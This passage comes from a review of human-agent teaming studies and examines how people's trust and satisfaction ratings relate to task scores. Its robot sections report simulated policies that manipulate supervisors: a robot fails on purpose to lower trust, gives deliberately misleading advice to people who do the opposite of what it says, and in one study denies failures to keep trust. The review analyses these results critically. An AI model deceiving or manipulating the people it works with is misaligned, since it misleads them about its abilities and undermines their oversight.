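After each round, participants used a slider to rate how much they agreed that the partner was predictable, an effective teammate and enjoyable to work with. McDonald and Gonzalez divided the slider into 21 steps and fitted a regression to estimate how each version affected the ratings when the score, kitchen and settings were the same. The table gives the estimates in steps, and its first two rows compare the fixed and controllable versions with the hidden one.

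| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Choosing the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Dividing the second row by the third expresses control in dishes. Control is equivalent to 1.55 / 1.25 = 1.24 dishes for perceived effectiveness and 1.39 / 1.23 = 1.13 dishes for enjoyment. If the two estimates behind the 1.24 are independent, their standard errors imply a range of about 0.8 to 1.6 dishes.

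Perceived effectiveness therefore rose, but the score did not. A designer who used this rating instead of the score would credit the controllable agent with more than one dish per round that the team did not deliver.

Most of the gain came from choosing the settings. Seeing the settings made the partner seem much more predictable but had no statistically significant effect on the other two ratings. This difference also suggests that people weren't just rating a version they liked higher on every item.

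There are two reasons to be careful with the exchange rate. First, people may take "effective as a teammate" partly to mean "does what I ask", and a partner that takes instructions is more effective in that sense. Second, people who choose the settings can pick ones that suit them, while the fixed version had random settings. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better match, which the regression can't remove because it adjusts for the settings in use but not for each person's preferences. A study could check this by asking everyone for their preferred settings and then giving half of them those settings without telling them.

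Perceived obedience was also more closely tied to perceived effectiveness when participants could control the partner. Participants who could see the settings rated how closely the partner had followed them. Each extra step on that rating went with 0.55 more steps of perceived effectiveness for the fixed version and 0.73 for the controllable one. In the same analysis, each extra dish went with 0.64 more steps, slightly less than a step of perceived obedience in the controllable version. But both ratings came from the same survey, which may have inflated the link between them.

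### Settings that earned less

In the last round in each kitchen, participants chose which version to play with, and the bonus for dishes still applied. A model fitted to these choices predicts that, in every kitchen, most people would pick the controllable partner if the scores were equal.

People often did not pick the settings that earned the most. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though different settings earned as much or more on average. In a fourth, they were split between two combinations, neither of which earned the most. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, the AI had to do all the potting, plating and delivering, and the great majority made the obvious choice to encourage everything.

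McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value predictability over points, since a partner with one job is easier to anticipate. But people may not have known how many points they were giving up. The settings had nine possible combinations, and participants had controlled the partner for only three rounds in that kitchen, so they could have tried at most three. Showing them the average earnings for each combination before they chose would help distinguish the two explanations.

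### Higher scores with only some higher ratings

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests an agent that tries to recognise its partner's strategy during play. Its 119 participants, three agents and five questionnaires match those of *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies*, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment.

The agent first sorts the strategies in its training data into groups. During a game, it uses each group to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the groups whose recent predictions were accurate. It then plays the style it has learned for the group with the most weight. The kitchen is harder than usual, with two recipes, three cooking stations and bonuses for fast deliveries. Each participant played one four-minute game with this agent and one with each of two others. One, GAMMA, had trained with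 artificially generated partners, and the other had trained directly with a fixed population of agents.

Teams scored significantly more with the new agent than with either of the others, but the ratings showed fewer differences. Fluency and trust were rated significantly higher for the new agent than for the agent trained with the fixed population, but the paper reports no such difference between the new agent and GAMMA. It also reports no significant result for workload, coordination or satisfaction, although one satisfaction item is directly about the team's performance.

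The missing differences may be partly due to excluded data. The researchers dropped inactive players from the scores and people who failed attention checks from the ratings. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the tests, about 86 people remained for the scores and only 64 for the ratings. With samples this small, the tests could have missed a real difference from GAMMA.

The human experiment in *Beyond Partner Diversity* is smaller but includes larger teams. Ten people each paired with an agent, and another 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. The new agent had learned to steer a team towards patterns of play that had earned high scores in training. The experiment compared it with two other agents in three kitchens and two team sizes, for a total of 12 score comparisons.

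Four of the 12 comparisons were significant, all in favour of the new agent. Two were in the Pipeline kitchen, which requires a long chain of steps. There the one-person teams averaged 251 points with the new agent, 217 with the second and 174 with GAMMA. The p-value for the comparison with GAMMA, 0.0039, is the smallest this test can give for ten people after correction, so all ten scored higher with the new agent. The other two came from the three-member teams in Forced Coordination.

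The ratings are much less informative. The paper charts average ratings for fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance, without significance tests, and describes the new agent as generally well regarded. Participants rated each agent once, after playing in all three kitchens, so each rating covers both the kitchen where the agent did clearly better and the two where it may not have. In three-member teams, some items also refer to "team members" in general, so a helpful human teammate could raise the ratings of a mediocre agent.

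People in the three-member teams trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents. The team's score can't explain this difference, because all three members share the same score.

### An older result from slot machines

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, compared how well an agent did alone, how well people did with its help, and how people rated it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines whose average payouts the player doesn't know. The player has to divide a limited number of turns between trying new machines and using the best one found so far. The task measure is regret, the expected payout from always playing the best machine minus the payout received, so lower is better.

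In the experiment, 52 people had 30 turns on six machines. On each turn they named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion and then made a final choice. One agent, UCB, suggested the machine with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the average payout of machine i so far, nᵢ is how often the player has used it and n is the total number of turns. The second term favours machines with few tries. A horizon-aware version shrank that term to zero by the last turn, when there is no longer any point in exploring. The other two agents picked the best machine so far but chose at random 10% or 90% of the time.

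| Agent | Regret alone | Trust | Usefulness | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| UCB | 23 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% random | 36 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% random | 40 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the ratings tracked how well each agent did alone, while the team's results did not. The table only loosely supports the claim about ratings. Alone, UCB had 13 points less regret than the 10% random agent, but people trusted and ranked the two equally. Teams also did about equally well with either agent, differing by 2 points. The two UCB agents differed by only 1 point alone, but teams did 6 points better with the horizon-aware one, and people rated it higher. In both comparisons, the ratings seem to match the team's results better than the agent's results alone.

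Ratings of the 10% random agent support the same conclusion. Some participants explored widely at first and then settled on one or two machines, while others kept exploring at a steady rate. The steady explorers gave this agent 4.5 for trust, and the others gave it 3.4. The steady explorers were also more likely to get their personal best with it (39% against 7%). The agent's solo performance was the same for everyone, so it can't explain these differences.

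The study also shows how hard it is to check self-reported reliance. People switched to the agent's suggestion on only about 4% of turns, yet the average rating for "I followed the agent's advice" was 4.7 for the horizon-aware agent. People may still have answered honestly, because they took 5.4 turns on average to reach a machine this agent would have suggested when they had no help, and fewer than two with help. They seem to have absorbed the advice and acted on it later, which a count of immediate switches misses.

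### Stated preference and actual choice in Coins

All the ratings so far record stated preferences, which are what people say they like. A revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) measured both with the game Coins in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*.

Two players move around a small room and collect coins, each of which is in one player's colour. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is in the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Each player has a separate score, so their interests only partly align. McKee and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, one rewarded only for its own points and one also rewarded for its partner's. They made a less skilled version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones.

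In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games and earned 10 cents a point. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. A second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. The third used the same rules with 301 people, who each played one game with one agent and then decided whether to play the next with the same agent or alone.

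McKee and colleagues tested how well three kinds of information predicted these preferences and choices. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for extra predictors. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a column.

| Predictor | Study 1, stated | Study 2, stated | Study 3, actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents they were | 1661.9 | 1608.7 | 372.5 |
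| Participant's score | 1697.2 | 2049.4 | 390.5 |
| Ratings of warmth and competence | 1611.2 | 1510.4 | 356.2 |

People tended to prefer agents they scored more with, but in all three studies their ratings of the agents predicted this preference better than the score did. In the third study, each additional point in an agent's warmth rating multiplied the odds of staying with that agent by 2.1. That raises a 50% chance of staying to 68%.

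After accounting for warmth, people in the first two studies preferred an agent less the more competent they thought it was. In the third study, competence had no significant effect. McKee and colleagues had not expected these results. The rules of the game may explain them, because a skilful selfish agent takes more of your coins and a clumsy one is easy to steal from. One participant wrote of a clumsy agent, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." Players in Overcooked share every point, so the results shouldn't carry over to that game.

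McKee and colleagues' studies show that warmth predicts both stated and revealed preferences, which they interpret as a close correspondence between the two. However, the stated preferences and actual choices came from different people, so we can't check whether each person's choice matched their stated preference. The questions also differed, and someone may prefer one agent to another but still want to play alone. A direct test would ask people which of two agents they prefer and then let them choose one for a paid game.

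### Rating an agent after learning the result

These experiments usually ask for ratings after a game, when people already know how it went. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) balanced the order of the agents and hid which one was playing, which removes any bias from an agent's reputation, but participants still rated coordination after each game. *NestRL* (2026) also gave its questionnaires after each round.

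Performance bonuses add to the problem. Participants in Li and colleagues' study could see their score as they played, and an on-screen message offered an extra 5 yuan for reaching a target, which in one kitchen was 160 points, or eight soups. Two players whose agents behaved identically could therefore rate them after different outcomes, if one delivered the eighth soup in the last second and won the bonus while the other was a moment too late. McDonald and Gonzalez paid by the dish, McKee and colleagues paid by the point, and the latent-strategies and bandit studies also paid performance bonuses. The team-steering study gave everyone the same $10 gift card, so participants had no financial reason to score well, though they could still enjoy doing so.

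Ratings can then follow the score partly because people read it off the screen. In the Controllable Complementarity experiment, an extra dish raised enjoyment by 1.23 steps, almost exactly as much as it raised perceived effectiveness (1.25 steps). People may enjoy a more effective partner that much more, but they may also have used the number of dishes to answer both questions.

This matters most when an evaluator adds the two measures. Suppose two agents are equally pleasant to work with, but one helps the team deliver two more dishes. If each dish adds half a step to people's enjoyment ratings, that agent is rated one step higher. An evaluator who treats one step as worth one dish would then credit it with three extra dishes instead of two, because they counted part of the score twice.

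Knowing the result is less of a problem if the rating is meant to predict whether people will keep using an agent. Real users usually find out how well they did, so a rating given without knowing this could predict their behaviour less well.

### Separating the rating from the score

The most direct remedy is to collect ratings before showing the score or paying the bonus. This works imperfectly in Overcooked because players can count the soups they deliver. A stronger design would randomly assign participants to see their score either before or after rating. The difference in ratings between the two groups would estimate the effect of displaying the score. Pausing the game for a rating before the first soup is ready would keep even players who count soups from knowing the result, but they would have seen less of the agent.

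Experimenters could also run a pilot study to choose two agents that score about the same with people, then compare their ratings. Any clear difference in the ratings would then have to come from something other than the score. Adjusting for the score afterwards, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, is easier but weaker. People's dislike of a partner can lower the score, as may have happened in Hanabi, so adjusting for the score removes some of the effect under study.

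Letting people choose a partner when their pay depends on it avoids the questionnaire, but their choice can reflect expected earnings as well as liking. People paid by the dish may choose a partner they find irritating because they think they will earn more. Telling them each partner's average score beforehand would reduce the guesswork, and varying the pay would show how much money their preference is worth to them. Suppose a dish earns 10 cents, both partners have the same average score, and someone keeps choosing the controllable partner until the other comes with an extra 20 cents. For that person, control is worth about two dishes. This exchange rate would be based on pay the person had turned down, unlike the figure of 1.24, which came from ratings.

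## Robot experiments in which trust and task reward conflict

A person supervising a robot can often stop it from acting, whereas a Hanabi player can't stop a partner they distrust from taking its turn. The supervisor's trust therefore partly determines how much of the task the robot does, so some researchers include trust in the model that a robot uses to choose its actions.

### Trust as a hidden state

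The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a task as a series of states. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability, but the robot can observe only part of each state. When trust is the hidden part, the robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these probabilities after seeing what the person does. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, accounting for how it will affect the person's later behaviour.

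*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents the trust-POMDP, a model for a robot arm that helps a person clear a table. The table holds three bottles of water, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the arm reaches for an object, the person can either let it continue or move the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome.

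| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust on Muir's questionnaire after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in.

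In the model, trust determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with the object it is reaching for. The probability that the person lets it continue is

P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure),

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Someone who gives the robot a 50% chance with the glass expects a reward of −3, so they let it continue only about 5% of the time. At a 75% chance the expected reward is zero and P is 50%, and at 90% P is 86%. Trust matters much less for the bottles, because dropping one costs nothing.

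Including trust improved the fit only slightly. The trust model's log-likelihood was −153.4, compared with −156.4 for a model in which people's beliefs about the robot never change. The trust model has at least three more parameters, so the two would roughly tie on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

### Bottles first, glass last

Chen and colleagues then compared two robots, both of which always succeeded. One ignored trust and moved the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The other followed the trust-POMDP, which moved the bottles first and the glass last. Either order earned 8 points if nobody intervened, so any difference in reward had to come from interventions.

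The trust-POMDP earned significantly more reward, both in an online experiment with 201 people (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006) and in a real-robot experiment with ten people per condition (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). The differences were about 0.4 and 1.5 standard deviations, though the second estimate is very uncertain with so few people. With the real robot, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

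However, average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones. People who let the first robot move the glass at the start would then have gained a lot of trust, which could offset the effect of the extra interventions. The trust ratings alone would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer the trust-POMDP.

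In this model, trust is only a means to reward. The reward table has no entry for trust, and the robot starts with the bottles only because a person who trusts it is less likely to take over the glass. If people couldn't step in, trust would have no value in the model.

The experiment also doesn't show that the robot needs to track trust. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always moves the cheapest objects first, which might have done just as well.

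### When lower trust earns more reward

If the robot instead drops the glass 90% of the time, letting it try earns (0.1 × 3) − (0.9 × 9) = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. Chen and colleagues computed the best policy for this case, allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

Under the resulting policy, the robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust before it reaches for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points of reward, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person takes over the glass by about 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). With the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to raise that chance by 38 percentage points.

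A policy that maximises trust starts with the glass, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to step in before they see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximises reward. The difference is about 0.06 standard deviations and is statistically significant (p < 0.001) only because there were so many runs.

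Deliberate failure improves calibration for the glass, since the robot can't handle it. But it also teaches the person that the robot can't lift a bottle, which is false. The model can't represent this problem because it treats trust as one number for the whole robot. It also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, which may stop being true once they learn that it fails on purpose.

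*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) describes these findings as a dilemma in which "maximizing task rewards often leads to decreased human trust", while maximising trust reduces reward. "Often" is too strong, because the conflict appeared only in simulations with an unreliable robot. In the experiments with people, the robot earned more reward with no significant change in trust.

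### Asking for help

In another experiment, reward and trust rose together. In *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an item or ask the person to do it by remote control. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1, and an attempt the person interrupted earned nothing.

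The robot succeeded with 75% of the hard items. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that people would let it try a hard item 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. An attempt is therefore worth an average of 0.94 × (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) = 1.18 points at high trust, more than the 1 point for asking, but only 0.54 points at low trust.

Their policy asks for help with a hard item unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73, which is almost exactly where trying and asking earn the same immediate reward. So the policy seems to work mainly by avoiding interruptions, with little need for a long-term plan to build trust.

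Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Trust scores afterwards were also higher for the robot that asked, at 50.7 compared with 44.9 (p = 0.034). The robot could not benefit from distrust in this experiment, because a person who distrusted it interrupted attempts worth making.

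*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) reports a similar test in which people also did a tracking task. The median score was 65.75 with a robot that asked for help and 57 with one that always tried, but only five people took part.

### Paying a robot to gain trust

A designer who wants trust for its own sake can add it to the reward. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They modeled trust as α / (α + β), where α grows each time the advice turns out right and β each time it turns out wrong.

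In one version, people with low trust tend to do the opposite of what the robot advises. At a trust level of 0.2 they do so 80% of the time, which makes them as easy to steer as people at 0.8, who follow the advice 80% of the time. A robot that maximised only task reward gave people with low trust the opposite of the right advice, and it pushed people with middling trust towards distrust. In another version, people with low trust ignored the advice and decided for themselves, so misleading them did not increase task reward. The conflict therefore depends on how people behave when they distrust the robot. The evidence for reverse psychology that Guo and colleagues cite comes from interactions between people.

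To discourage this manipulation, they add a bonus to the task reward Rₘ at each site k:

Rₜ(k) = Rₘ(k) + λ(k) × 1(trust gained)

The last term is 1 if the robot's action raises trust and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth, so the bonus mainly encourages the robot to build trust early.

The table shows the average task reward when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot assumes that people use reverse psychology. These averages exclude the bonus, and numbers closer to zero are better.

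| What distrustful people actually do | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the advice | −768 | −833 |
| Ignore the advice | −809 | −763 |

The bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 whether or not the robot was right that people use reverse psychology. It lowered the task reward by 65 points when the robot was right, but raised it by 46 points when the robot was wrong, because without it the robot gave misleading advice that did not have the intended effect. When people did use reverse psychology and trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the task reward by only 3 points.

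### Limiting the cost in advance

The designer still has to choose λ without knowing how much task reward it will cost. Guo and colleagues' 2023 paper addresses this with reward shaping, which adds a bonus of the form

Rᵗ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and here it rises with the person's good experiences of the robot. If γ is 1 and the potential goes from 2 to 5, 4 and then 6, the bonuses are 3, −1 and 2. They add up to 4, which is just the last potential minus the first. With discounting, the total over N rounds is

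γᴺ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

Every policy starts from the same state, so the total bonuses of two policies can differ only because of their final potentials. The robot will give up task reward only if it gains at least as much in bonus. Guo and colleagues prove that the expected loss of task reward is at most ε if the new policy's expected final potential exceeds the old one's by at most γ⁻ᴺε.

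For their trust model, they use

Rᵗ = [γ⁻ᴺε / (N wₛ)] × (γα′ − α),

where α and α′ are the values before and after the step, and wₛ is the amount that a success adds to α. With this formula, each success adds ε/N to the total discounted bonus, whenever it happens. In a mission with 15 sites and an ε of 30, each correct piece of advice is worth 2 points, so the robot can never gain more than 30 points by seeking trust.

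The designer can therefore set a limit on the loss in units of task reward, without working out the whole Pareto front. But someone still has to decide how much reward to give up for trust, and the method doesn't guarantee any particular gain in trust. The limit applies to the average loss, so the loss on a single mission can be larger, and it holds only if the robot's model of the person is correct. Guo and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, not with people. In the simulation, larger values of ε led the robot to give honest advice at more levels of trust.

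Their model also assumes that only correct advice builds trust, but people respond to other things too, which a robot rewarded for trust could learn to exploit. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), denying a failure was the robot's most effective way to prevent a loss of trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68% of participants expressed high trust in a robot that was often wrong but attentive, compared with 30% when it was often wrong and inattentive. People in a small pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), trusted a social robot more when it adapted its dialogue and offered help unprompted, although their accuracy on the task did not reliably differ. Language models trained on people's approval raise a similar problem.

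### A soldier's health against mission time

In all these models the designer decides what each outcome is worth, but researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere let participants decide, in a simulated mission with two conflicting objectives. A soldier has 25 minutes to search 40 sites, 23 of which contain a threat. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat and a software agent recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. A soldier who meets a threat without the robot loses 5 points of health.

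Before each mission, participants move a slider to show how much they care about saving health compared with saving time. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use the answer as the weight w in a weighted sum:

Performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

Suppose one participant sets w to 0.8 and another sets it to 0.2, and consider two invented missions. In the faster one, the armoured robot is used 12 fewer times, which saves three minutes, or 12% of the mission time. But the soldier meets six more threats unprotected and loses 30 more health points, out of an assumed 100.

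| | Health left | Time left | Score with w = 0.8 | Score with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful mission | 90% | 10% | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| Fast mission | 60% | 22% | 52.4 | 29.6 |

The careful mission is better for the first participant and the fast one is better for the second. Their weights also imply different decisions at each site. Sending the robot uses 1% of the time, so it improves the expected score if the chance of a threat is above (1 − w) / 5w. This threshold is 5% for the first participant and 80% for the second.

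### What participants' own weights gain and lose

With these weights, the evaluator doesn't penalise someone for pursuing the objective they said they cared about. If the evaluator used the same fixed weight for both participants, it would score at least one of them against an aim they don't share.

But the scores are no longer comparable between people. The same careful mission scores 74 for one participant and 26 for the other, so the average across participants depends on what they wanted as well as on how the missions went. If teams usually finish with more health than time, people who care about health will get higher scores for identical play.

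All the experiments tested several agents with the same participants, which removes much of this problem. However, participants set the slider again before every mission. Someone who moved it from 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the careful mission's score from 74 to 66, even if the mission went exactly the same way.

The weights are also self-reports, and people may not act on them. Someone who sets the slider to 0.5 but sends the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat reaches 10% behaves as if their weight were 0.67. The adaptive agent in these experiments estimates each person's weight from their choices, so researchers could compare those estimates with the slider settings. They could also report health and time separately, and rescore every mission with one common set of weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

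### What happened when the agent adopted people's weights

The experiments compared three agents. The non-learner kept its own weights and assumed that the participant shared them. The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and adopted them. The third agent estimated the participant's weights but used them only to predict the participant's trust and behaviour.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the agents with 12 people, who trusted the adaptive learner most. The paper reports no performance score. Bhat and Shi then ran two larger experiments. In one, with 30 people, the agents started with weights estimated from earlier participants, most of whom cared more about health. In the other, with 24 people, the agents started without this information. The 24 may include the original 12, since the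 earlier experiment had the same design and was still collecting data when the paper was written.

The table leaves out the third agent, whose results in the 24-person experiment were close to the non-learner's.

| | Non-learner, 30 people | Adaptive, 30 people | Non-learner, 24 people | Adaptive, 24 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust over all sites (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
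| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Muir's questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 60.6 |
| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Agreements with the advice (out of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

In the 24-person experiment, the adaptive agent did significantly better on every measure in the table except performance. People also thought they had performed better with it. In the 30-person experiment, the only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive agent. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

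The two experiments together suggest that people's trust depends on whether the agent has suitable weights, and that learning the weights during the mission helps only if the starting weights are poor. Bhat and Shi describe performance in the 24-person experiment as maintained, but scores differed by 5.7 points with standard deviations of 16 to 19, so there may have been a real gain. This difference is also smaller than the 8 points by which the participant above changed their score just by moving the slider.

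### Trust during the mission and at the end

Participants rated their trust after every site, so these experiments can show whether it rose or fell, which a single rating at the end could not. Trust in the non-learner at the last rating was below its average in the 24-person experiment (0.33 against 0.42) and above it in the 30-person experiment (0.81 against 0.73). People seem to have lost trust in the agent with unsuitable weights and gained it in the one with suitable weights.

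The choice of measure also affected which differences were significant in the 12-person study. On Muir's questionnaire after the mission, the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than the other two agents. Its average rating over all sites was significantly higher than the non-learner's but not significantly higher than the third agent's, possibly because the average includes the early sites, where the adaptive agent hadn't yet learned much about the person.

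Outcome bias can also affect ratings given after each site. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a very cautious person working with an equally cautious agent. Trust was generally low even though their weights matched, because the agent maximised expected reward while the simulated person judged it by results. If a site has a 30% chance of a threat, advice to send the armoured robot will seem to waste time in 70% of cases, even when it is right for someone who cares mostly about health.

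### Agreement is not the same as reliance

The 2024 chapter, which reports the same 24 participants, attributes the rise from 28 to 36 agreements to the adaptive agent learning to recommend what people would have done anyway, not to people relying on it more. According to the chapter, people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made similar choices with every agent.

To measure reliance, researchers would need to know what people would have chosen without the advice. At a random sample of sites in the search missions, researchers could ask people to choose before showing them the advice, as happened on every turn of the slot machine experiment.

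Interventions are easier to interpret, because a person who stops the robot has clearly chosen not to rely on it. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated trust from interventions alone and compared the estimates with ratings that participants gave after each shelf. The median estimate rose with the rating, but the estimates varied widely at middling ratings and nobody rated their trust below 3 on the scale of 0 to 10, so the researchers overstate the match when they call the two "isomorphic". The estimates may still be good enough for a robot that can't keep stopping to ask questions. Self-reports and behaviour also differed in the 30-person search experiment, where people said they would rely less on the adaptive agent but agreed with it just as often.

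### Ratings that change after the session

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that the agent rated highest during a task can differ from the one rated highest afterwards. Their 19 participants had to keep a crosshair on a target, watch gauges, manage fuel tanks and answer radio messages simultaneously, with an agent that could take over one task at a time. Each participant worked with a rule-based agent and one of two learned agents. One learned agent was trained entirely on earlier data, while the other, the "fine-tuned" agent, continued to learn during the session.

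Participants answered short questions after each of seven 7.5-minute blocks and filled in longer questionnaires after the session.

| | Rule-based | Learned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, during (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I trust the AI", after (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "I can rely on the AI", after (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| Fluency, during (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
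| Team "worked fluently together", after (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.20 |
| Workload, during (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Workload, after (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

Participants' workload ratings ranked the agents in the same order during the session and in the questionnaires afterwards. For trust and fluency, they rated the learned agent highest during the session but generally favoured the fine-tuned agent in the questionnaires. Singh and colleagues say the fine-tuned agent was trusted most when they discuss the questionnaires, but they conclude that the learned agent consistently did better on trust, workload and fluency.

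Only nine or ten people used each learned agent, so chance could explain the reversal. The questions also differed, and ratings of the direct statement "I trust the AI" hardly differed between agents. The fine-tuned agent may also have improved as it learned, and people may have remembered the later part of the session best. If so, its ratings should have risen from block to block, which researchers could check in existing data.

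No agent was best at all four tasks, so the task measures don't show which ratings to believe. The learned agent had the lowest tracking error and the fastest responses to the gauges. The rule-based agent was best at managing fuel, and the fine-tuned agent was best at radio messages. Participants rated their own performance lowest with the learned agent, although it was best at two of the tasks.

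## Studies of people working with language-model agents

A language-model agent is software built on a model like those behind ChatGPT that can also act, for example by running code or editing a document. Some of the robot experiments gave each success or failure a set number of points, but planning a holiday or fixing a program with a language-model agent has no such preset score, so researchers have to construct a task measure. They usually start from the quality of the finished product, the time it took, or the effort the person put into the conversation.

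### Grading work that has no score

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a shared workspace in which a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. Both can edit the same document and send messages without taking turns. The delivery rate is the share of sessions that produce a finished piece of work within a step limit. Task performance is the quality of the finished work, scored from 0 to 1. People also rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

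One agent can complete more tasks than another but produce lower-quality results. In tests where a language model played the user, an agent built on GPT-4o delivered 87.3% of travel plans when it worked alone, with an average quality of 0.591. When it collaborated with the simulated user, it delivered 74.5%, with an average quality of 0.641. Collaborating scores higher if only delivered plans count, but working alone scores higher if a missing plan counts as zero (0.873 × 0.591 = 0.52, compared with 0.745 × 0.641 = 0.48).

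In tests with real users, the best collaborative agents beat fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The users judged which result was better, so this measure of task performance partly depends on their preferences, unlike a Hanabi score, which a program can check.

Counting output avoids asking for opinions, but the result depends on what evaluators count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but didn't release as much new software. Counting lines of code would have shown a much larger gain from the tools than counting releases.

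### Quality minus interaction cost

Two teams can produce equally good work after very different amounts of conversation. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, combine the two quantities into an index for each session i:

P(i) = z(Qᵢ) − z(Cᵢ)

Q is the quality of the finished work and C is the cost of the interaction. Both are z-scores within a task, so a travel plan is compared only with other travel plans. The index has the same form as PARADISE, success minus costs, but sets both weights to 1 instead of learning them from satisfaction.

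A language model grades quality from 1 to 5 against written criteria. A travel plan gets a 5 if it covers every day realistically, names the flights, hotels and restaurants, and respects the traveller's budget and interests. Cost is a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process:

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The agent's tokens count half because people read faster than they write. If someone types 400 tokens and the agent replies with 3,000, the weighted total is 400 + 1,500 = 1,900.

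Imai and colleagues applied the index to 184 Collaborative Gym sessions that ended in a finished product. They also collected 42 sessions in which students used GPT-5.1 to study a large set of real ChatGPT conversations. Each student had to propose a hypothesis, test it with code, and submit a chart with a short interpretation.

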